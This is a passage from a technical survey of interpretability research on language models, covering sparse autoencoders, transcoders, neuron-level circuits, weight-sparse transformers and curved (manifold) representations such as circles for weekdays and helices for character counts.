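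Because the graph treats attention as fixed, it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. In the graph for the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence, and the researchers suspect that it acts by directing attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover this. Researchers outside Anthropic can make graphs for some open models with the software released in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but training the transcoders takes a lot of computing time. Barez and colleagues report about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and say that few studies have used cross-layer transcoders so far.

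### Which dictionary is the right one?

Neurons are at least fixed by the network's design, whereas features depend on a second network that researchers train. The second network's size, penalty and random starting point all affect which features they find.

Larger dictionaries divide features into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 directions that had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 directions had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that decodes to ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. Their dictionary of 16,384 directions had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

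The team suggested that the network has a finite set of true features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster. A larger dictionary would then show finer detail, like a microscope at higher magnification. They also said there may be no correct number of features, for instance if some features are continuous surfaces. They took no position on whether networks are made of features or features are just a convenient description.

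Absorption is more damaging because it makes labels unreliable. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "starts with S" that doesn't respond to the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Anyone using the first feature as a detector would miss the word. Training favors absorption because it lowers the penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and the rest of the meaning of "short" are perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. With two separate features, the penalty is 2·λ. A single feature halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations with a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41·λ.

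Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers repeat the training from another random start, often fewer than half of the features stay the same, although common ones are more stable and broad groups of meanings tend to recur. This seems to conflict with the 2023 study, which compared two separately trained transformers and found that a typical feature in one had a close match in the other, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But 0.72 still allows for considerable differences, and the 2023 model was tiny. Features seem to recur more than neurons, but researchers can't rely on any particular feature to reappear.

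The underlying problem is that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that a sparse autoencoder shows only that a set of directions gives a sparse description with low error, not that the set is unique. They also cite work in which automatically written explanations scored well even on random structure. The 2023 team tried a similar control, training an autoencoder on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Most of the features they could interpret there responded to one token each. This result makes their examples more convincing, but high automatic scores alone are weak evidence for a dictionary. One possible solution is to change the model. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that trains the language model together with its dictionary and keeps the directions close to perpendicular,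 so that each list of activations has only one description.

Every dictionary also reconstructs activations imperfectly. In the 2023 study, replacing the activations with their reconstructions worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as deleting the MLP layer did. A dictionary with 131,072 features and a lower penalty reduced this to 5.5%, but it had 256 features for every neuron. The largest Haiku transcoder still had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active on each token.

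Results on practical tasks have been mixed. Barez and colleagues report that dictionaries with better scores for sparsity and reconstruction don't reliably work better in practice. They recommend probes or other supervised methods when the concept is already known, and sparse autoencoders mainly for exploring. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique that also writes activations as sums of directions, has matched sparse autoencoders in small tests. Probe directions have limits too. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a probe detects a concept accurately, but pushing the activations along the same direction doesn't reliably change the behaviour. These cases contradict the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the same direction can be used both to detect a concept and to change it.

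### The strong feature hypothesis

Even a perfect dictionary would explain the whole network only if everything in the network were a direction. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputes that everything is in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepts the weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, but disputes the strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features that way. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning people can understand by itself. Combined with the strong hypothesis, this implies that a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

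Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" and "greyhound" both look like simple concepts, and it is unclear whether a network should have a direction for each. A larger dictionary of directions might even hide the real structure. If a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, a big enough dictionary may learn nine, one for every coloured shape. The description then has more parts but no longer shows that colour and shape vary separately. At the extreme, a dictionary could contain one direction for every example, which would explain nothing.

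A list of active features may also omit how those features fit together. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that most computer programs use structures much richer than a set of items, and asks whether networks do too. For instance, "a red circle and a blue square" and "a blue circle and a red square" involve the same two colours and two shapes. Adding the four directions for these features gives the same sum for both phrases, so a network that tells them apart must represent more than this sum.

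Another objection is that a direction could have a job in the network's computation but no meaning outside it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Researchers who look for features by reading the texts that activate them would probably dismiss a direction that works like this counter as uninterpretable.

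The most far-reaching argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess player may have an explicit picture of the board, but if choosing a move always required another inner picture, the explanation would never end. At some point the system must act correctly without one. A network might therefore tacitly represent how knights move without having a feature for the rule. Likewise, saying that a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature doesn't explain how that feature detects Arabic. Smith also gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero, which may choose a move because of a search through hundreds of moves, without the reasons being stored in any single place.

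Several of these points have answers. The counter challenges the assumption that every feature is easy to understand, but not the claim that features are directions. Attribution graphs also partly describe features by their use. The label "Say D first" describes what a feature does to the output, and the lines into the Arabic feature would at least begin to explain how it works. Ordinary program code around the network carries out most of AlphaZero's search, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of that kind inside a language model's weights.

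Apparent counterexamples have sometimes turned out to be linear. Bricken and colleagues recall a case in which one team found that a network didn't represent certain features as directions, and Neel Nanda then described the features differently and found that it did. This supports the linear hypothesis but also makes it hard to refute, because someone can always propose that the right concepts are still missing. A convincing refutation would need a mechanism that clearly does something in the network and that no set of directions describes well. Barez and colleagues think there is now substantial evidence of such mechanisms, and treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

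How much this matters depends on the purpose. The weak hypothesis may be enough for finding out whether a model has a feature for a particular kind of deception, since one clear example settles it. But some researchers have hoped to list every feature of a model and check that none is dangerous. An Anthropic team with a dictionary of 34 million features thought there might be orders of magnitude more to find. Smith objects that a model could pursue a goal without having a feature for it, much as bacteria act in ways that help them reproduce without representing that aim. Even a complete list of features would then miss the goal.

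## Can the neuron-and-connection picture be made to work after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Some researchers now defend using neurons as the units of explanation, either by measuring them more carefully in ordinary models or by training new models in which each neuron has so few connections that a person can follow them.

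### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 459,000 neurons in 32 MLP layers. They asked how few of these neurons are enough to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. For each of four sentence types, the researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

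Their measure, m, is how much higher the model scores the right form of the verb than the wrong one. To test a circuit, they fix every neuron outside it at its average value. Two ratios then describe the result:

```
faithfulness = (m(circuit only) - m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) - m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all but circuit) - m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) - m(nothing))
```

"Nothing" means every neuron is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model favours the right verb by 4 points, and by 0 points when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit still gives 0.4 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. Both ratios are necessary because networks often have redundant parts. If either of two groups of neurons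 can do the job alone, each group has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other group can still do the job without it.

The biggest improvement came from measuring the activations h of an MLP layer's neurons instead of the layer's output W·h, where W is its output matrix. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier studies had used the numbers in W·h when they compared neurons with sparse autoencoders. Those numbers aren't neurons in the classical sense, because only h has a privileged basis. A single active neuron can change all 4,096 numbers in W·h, so one neuron can look like thousands of parts. Using h made circuits of the same quality about 100 times smaller.

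Sparse autoencoders still did slightly better at this point. Testing every combination of neurons would take far too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's contribution and keep the neurons with the highest scores. The usual method, integrated gradients, changes an activation in steps and adds up the estimated effects on the output. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which simplifies the model by holding the attention patterns and some other nonlinear steps fixed, then calculates all the contributions in one pass. They used the simplified model only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is about as few as the number of autoencoder features needed. This count treats a neuron as separate at each position in the sentence. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models showed a similar pattern.

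This removes one of the main arguments for replacing neurons with features. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, and nobody has to train a second network to find them. But the evidence is weaker for connections, the other half of the picture. When Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and kept only the strongest connections among them, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. That is too many for a person to follow in a diagram, even though a person could read descriptions of 200 neurons.

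A small circuit doesn't require each neuron to have only one meaning. A neuron with five meanings can be useful for agreement if the four unrelated to agreement rarely come up in the test sentences. One neuron in the agreement circuit is easy to name because it responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive ones on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Many of Llama's neurons need two descriptions like this, one for their positive activations and one for their negative ones.

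Transcoders, which were meant to replace neurons as units of analysis, also provide evidence for neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many of the features active in late layers closely match single MLP neurons. Only these features corresponded stably to something in the original layer, while the others varied more between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons are a stronger basis than researchers commonly assume, but that the model also uses structure that doesn't match single neurons and will take better methods to explain.

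### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues then repeated a well-known case that other researchers had explained with features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". Their attribution graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

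Arora and colleagues asked Llama 50 questions of this kind. For the Dallas question, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The labels are approximate, since one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

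To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggests. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states. The "state" group did not affect the top answer. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

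The two studies found the same intermediate step using different models and units, so the step is probably not an artefact of either method. The agreement on all six groups is weaker evidence, because Arora and colleagues knew the earlier groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. The feature-based account is also selective, since Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

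Neurons may have an advantage for tracing several steps of reasoning. Cross-layer transcoders can leave out intermediate steps, as in the Copenhagen example, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) confirms this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. Neuron circuits can't fail this way because they use the model's own neurons rather than a learned replacement. But RelP also treats attention as fixed, so neuron circuits, like attribution graphs, don't explain it.

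Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically sorts a circuit's neurons into groups and describes each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the descriptions to a language model and asked it to group them. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals.

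### Training with almost every weight at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI whose neurons have far fewer connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections, so training tends to keep each concept in a few neurons.

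Sparse weights also give the residual stream meaningful axes, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero and exceed the limit on connections. Gao and colleagues can therefore treat each number in the stream, which they call a channel, as a part of the circuit.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the network was fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

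One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark. It detects that there is a quotation mark.
2. Another neuron in that layer is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. It records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
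4. The last token always has a positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value leads to a double closing mark and a negative value to a single one.

```
opening mark --> detector neuron --> key   (where to look)  --+
opening mark --> type neuron     --> value (what to copy)   --+--> closing mark
```

As a made-up example, if the query times the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of nine other tokens, the head gives the mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of its attention. If the type is +1 or −1 at the mark and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94.

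The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full. It is about as easy to follow as the textbook network for exclusive-or, but training produced it. The neurons, key and value have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training data. The circuit also includes an attention head, so even this circuit is more than neurons joined by fixed weights.

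### A circuit that predicted its own failures

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One channel in an attention head detects opening brackets. The head attends equally to all the tokens so far, so it outputs the channel's average over them. A later head makes the model predict two closing brackets only if this average exceeds a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. In a text of ten tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. In a text of 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, so we would expect the model to mistake the nested list for a flat one.

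Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model as well as the circuit, and the model did fail on long nested lists. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Few explanations of trained networks have predicted new mistakes this precisely. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training.

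The simplified drawing of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 connections. It leaves out the main channels' 283 connections to the rest of the network, as well as 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Small circuits can be wrong

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task without being what the network uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with a model trained on short stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Drori then ran the circuit search on an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was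 right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

A more realistic test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". If the two people always have different genders, a model can choose either the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second name. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 for same-gender pairs, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times on mixed-gender pairs, and 77 runs found a circuit that performed well on them. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun for same-gender pairs.

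Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. The search keeps whatever nodes give the right answer, and with so many to choose from, it can find combinations whose errors happen to cancel. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori thinks averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because its predictions held in the complete model.

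A reader who commented on Drori's post suspects that the neuron circuits in ordinary models have the same problem, but hasn't checked. The problem may be smaller there, because Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their estimated contributions and don't search for the combination that gives the best answer. But a faithfulness close to 1 on sentences like those used to find a circuit wouldn't rule the problem out, because Drori's wrong circuits also did well on such sentences.

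### What a single weight is for

If the connections are meaningful, we should be able to say what an individual connection is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to automate this. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

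They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply had to recover no more than 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of the text, which excludes rules that succeed by covering almost everything. The strictest test required the average score over ten new pieces of text to be reliably high.

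| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m (mixed text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The share of weights with a reliable rule is about six times as high in the sparse model trained on stories as in the dense model with the same design and training data. Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable rule. Some of them may have a job that the rules can't express, such as responding to text "inside a string", because the rules use only a few neighbouring tokens. Weights with a large effect on the model were more likely to have a reliable rule, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

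The rules describe when a weight matters but not what effect it has. They can still add detail to a neuron's label. In the Python model, one neuron responds mostly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits, so the label "numbers" covers several narrower functions.

### Few active neurons instead of few connections

A less demanding restriction is to limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight highest activations and sets the rest to zero. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron, then used it to predict which new texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were correct 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons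 in an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for guessing. For an ordinary model with just as many neurons, the figure was only 66.7%, so the extra neurons alone don't explain the improvement.

For the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give the next word, "eat", about 95% of its usual probability. Some respond to the latest words, others respond to a character being hungry, and others directly promote "eat". When the researchers reversed a hunger neuron's activation and made it five times as strong, the model became much less likely to say "eat" and more likely to say unrelated verbs such as "spin". They tried 15 more prompts and found circuits this faithful for 14 of them, with a median of 12 neurons.

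Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew mainly on about 150 neurons in the sparse layer. One such neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. This result fits Elhage and colleagues' account of superposition and shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons. But ordinary models don't learn by copying a sparse layer, so their polysemantic neurons may have another origin.

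### Putting the functions on the lines

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks keep the dots and lines but swap their jobs. Barez and colleagues list them among the designs intended to be interpretable from the start. Instead of a weight, each line has its own function φ, which training shapes, and each dot only adds:

```
ordinary network:            y = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b)

Kolmogorov–Arnold network:   y = φ1(x1) + φ2(x2)
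```

Exclusive-or then takes three lines instead of six. Two lines pass x1 and x2 unchanged to a dot that adds them, and the third applies φ(s) = s·(2 − s) to the sum s. This gives 0 for a sum of 0, 1 for a sum of 1, and 0 for a sum of 2.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are named after a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range can be built by adding and nesting continuous functions of one variable. A person can plot each of these one-variable functions and may recognise a square or a sine wave. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the functions will be simple, and a large network would have too many curves to inspect.

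### The price of readable networks

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply full matrices. They expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed about a day to explain each circuit, and the team chose the three that looked simplest. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. They also think more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

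One way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to use them to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse and a dense model together, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used models with only four layers.

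Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix of an already trained model as the product of two sparse matrices, which avoids having to train a sparse model. They have tried this on a single matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. The units in their circuits lie between the two sparse matrices, so the method keeps the number of connections small but does not use the model's own neurons as units.

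## Do networks compute with curves and regions rather than directions?

A direction suits anything that varies by degree. The days of the week form a cycle, so a model that lined them up along one direction from Monday to Sunday would put those two days at opposite ends, even though Sunday comes just before Monday. If the model spaced the days evenly around a circle instead, each day would be next to the days before and after it.

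A position on a circle takes two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle. Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, 0.62, but their sines are 0.78 and −0.78. A single direction can hold only one of the two numbers, so the circle needs a plane.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for such shapes in language models. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into simpler features. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they could vary independently, and dog breeds might be reducible because only one applies at a time. The researchers grouped sparse autoencoder directions that point roughly the same way and plotted the activations that each group reconstructs. Days of the week and months formed circles in GPT-2 and Mistral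 7B. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. At the word "Monday", the researchers moved the position on the circle to the point for another day and set the rest of the activations to their average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new day's answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer's activations from a question about that day. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

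The model therefore uses the circle to identify which day the question named, but it may do the arithmetic some other way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations into a plain addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and it never named a month. A model that moved round the circle of months would have no 14 to copy, because 14 and 2 are the same point on that circle. The model does use circles to add, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as digits do. In one layer, 28 MLP neurons do most of the adding, and removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

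### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the days form a circle, and not just seven points, the positions between them should also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B, where the representation of "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and that of "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The researchers also gave the model texts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activations halfway to the next day along the circle, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size off the circle,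 along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

Sentences that leave the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps between days either. They mostly moved the activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the preceding words mainly shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the days formed seven separate clusters.

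They describe the result as seven spokes. Seven spokes in a plane are much like the pentagon that five overlapping features form in two dimensions, so directions describe the days fairly well, although a plain list of directions would omit their order. But Gupta and colleagues point out that days are already separate, so a model's representation of them may be especially likely to look discrete. A quantity with many values is a fairer test of whether models use curves.

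### How a model decides to break a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025) studied one such quantity in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens rather than characters. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

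The researchers averaged the activations at each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A probe along a single direction also predicts the count very well (R² of 0.985), so someone who used only this probe would have concluded that the model stores the count as a direction.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the model to store the count on a curve. Spacing 150 counts far enough apart to distinguish on a straight line would require very large activations at one end, while on a curve the activations can all have a similar size. A curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at each line break. If an attention head's query and key were single numbers, their product would be something like count times width, which keeps growing as the count increases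 and has no special value near the end of a line.

With a curve, the head can rotate one quantity before comparing it with the other. As a simplified example, suppose both lie on a circle with 2° per character, and the head turns the count forward by 10°, or five characters:

```
score = cos(2° × (width - count - 5))

width 50,  count 45:    cos(0°)  = 1
width 150, count 145:   cos(0°)  = 1
width 50,  count 20:    cos(50°) = 0.64
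```

The score is highest with five characters left, whatever the line width. The real heads do much the same with the twisted curve, and they attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word at right angles to each other, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

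Interventions support this account. Within the six dimensions alone, replacing the average activations for a count of 42 characters with those for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect were mostly symbols used in code.

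### Moving along the curve or straight across

If a model represents a quantity as a curve, moving its activations along the curve should change the quantity better than moving them in a straight line. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, demonstrates this with a simulated car in a valley. Goodfire trained a network to predict the next image from the current one and a push to the left or right. The network turns each image into 64 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the points for different car positions form a curve. Moving the activations along this curve made the car move smoothly up the hill. Moving them in a straight line garbled the image, and on some paths the car suddenly jumped to another place.

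The demonstration exaggerates the contrast somewhat. According to the caption, the frames Goodfire displays online are blends of the 20 nearest real states, so frames away from the curve look blurred whatever the network itself would have drawn. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the demonstration, reports blurring in the network's own decoded images too. But it calculates the car's probable position from distances to points on the curve, which also favours the curve.

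The paper's tests on Llama 3.1 8B don't have this problem, because they use the model's own answers. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations along the curve from one weekday to another, each day in between became likely in turn. When they followed a straight path instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the outputs were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs along the curve than along the straight path.

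Those changes were in layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues made the same kind of change in layer 2, the answers moved in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly between days. Smooth steering near the output therefore doesn't show that the whole model treats the days as a continuous curve.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, also tested how much the shape matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to bring its number circles closer to perfect ones, without training it on any answers. Accuracy on month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than with ordinary training on the answers (71.9%). Training on an ideal helix for character counts reduced the average line-break error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, though ordinary training reduced it to 4.6. These results suggest that the shapes matter, but most of the improvement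 on month questions evidently depended on something else that the training changed in the model. When the researchers copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy reached just 37.3%.

### Building a curve from directions

Someone who prefers directions can reply that a curve can be built from a few of them. For example, with six directions spaced 60° apart around a circle, the point at 30° is 0.58 times the direction at 0° plus 0.58 times the direction at 60°, and other points work the same way with different strengths. Claude's character counts fit this pattern, since ten dictionary features, with two or three active at a time, closely reproduce the whole curve of 150 averages. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. Engels and colleagues also accept that their circles are "linear" in the sense that each lies in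 a flat plane.

The description in features is longer, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a "complexity tax". Goodfire's example is a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder breaks the curve into 23 features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolution and right triangles. None of the labels refers to rhyme. However, 17 of the 23 concern words or names containing the letters "or", which a person who saw them together would probably notice. But the labels don't show the order from good rhymes to bad ones, and a person would first have to pick these 23 features out of a dictionary of tens of thousands.

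Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a way to find such groups automatically, by clustering features that are active together. In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered several curves, including one for temperature that runs from a feature for cold weather to a feature for extreme heat. Directions can therefore help researchers discover curves. Gurnee and colleagues also needed features to work out which quantities to probe for, after their first attempts with probes failed. Automatic labels are a weaker guide, since T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication in open models, found that they often miss a feature's role in counting.

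Both views can reproduce the same activations, so reconstruction can't show which is right. A better test is whether ordinary inputs land between the known points and the model treats them as values in between. Character counts fit this pattern well, but days of the week fit it poorly. It also matters whether later layers use the curve as a whole. In Claude, one rotation lets a head compare the count with any line width, while a description in features needs a separate weight for each pair of count and width features. If later layers used each feature for something different, describing the curve would add little to a list of directions.

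### Regions where the network is linear

Directions and curves both describe activations, but neither describes what the nonlinear functions do to them. For ReLU neurons there is an exact way to do that. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is above zero and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches, a network with one hidden layer is just a linear map plus a constant:

y = W2·D(x)·W1·x + constant

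W1 and W2 are the two weight matrices. D(x) is a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else. The constant depends on the biases and, like D(x), changes only when a neuron switches. Inputs that share a pattern of on and off neurons form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and each side is where one neuron switches.

The exclusive-or network that counts its inputs has three regions, which depend only on the sum s = x1 + x2:

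| Region | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | on | off | s |
| s > 1 | on | on | 2 − s |

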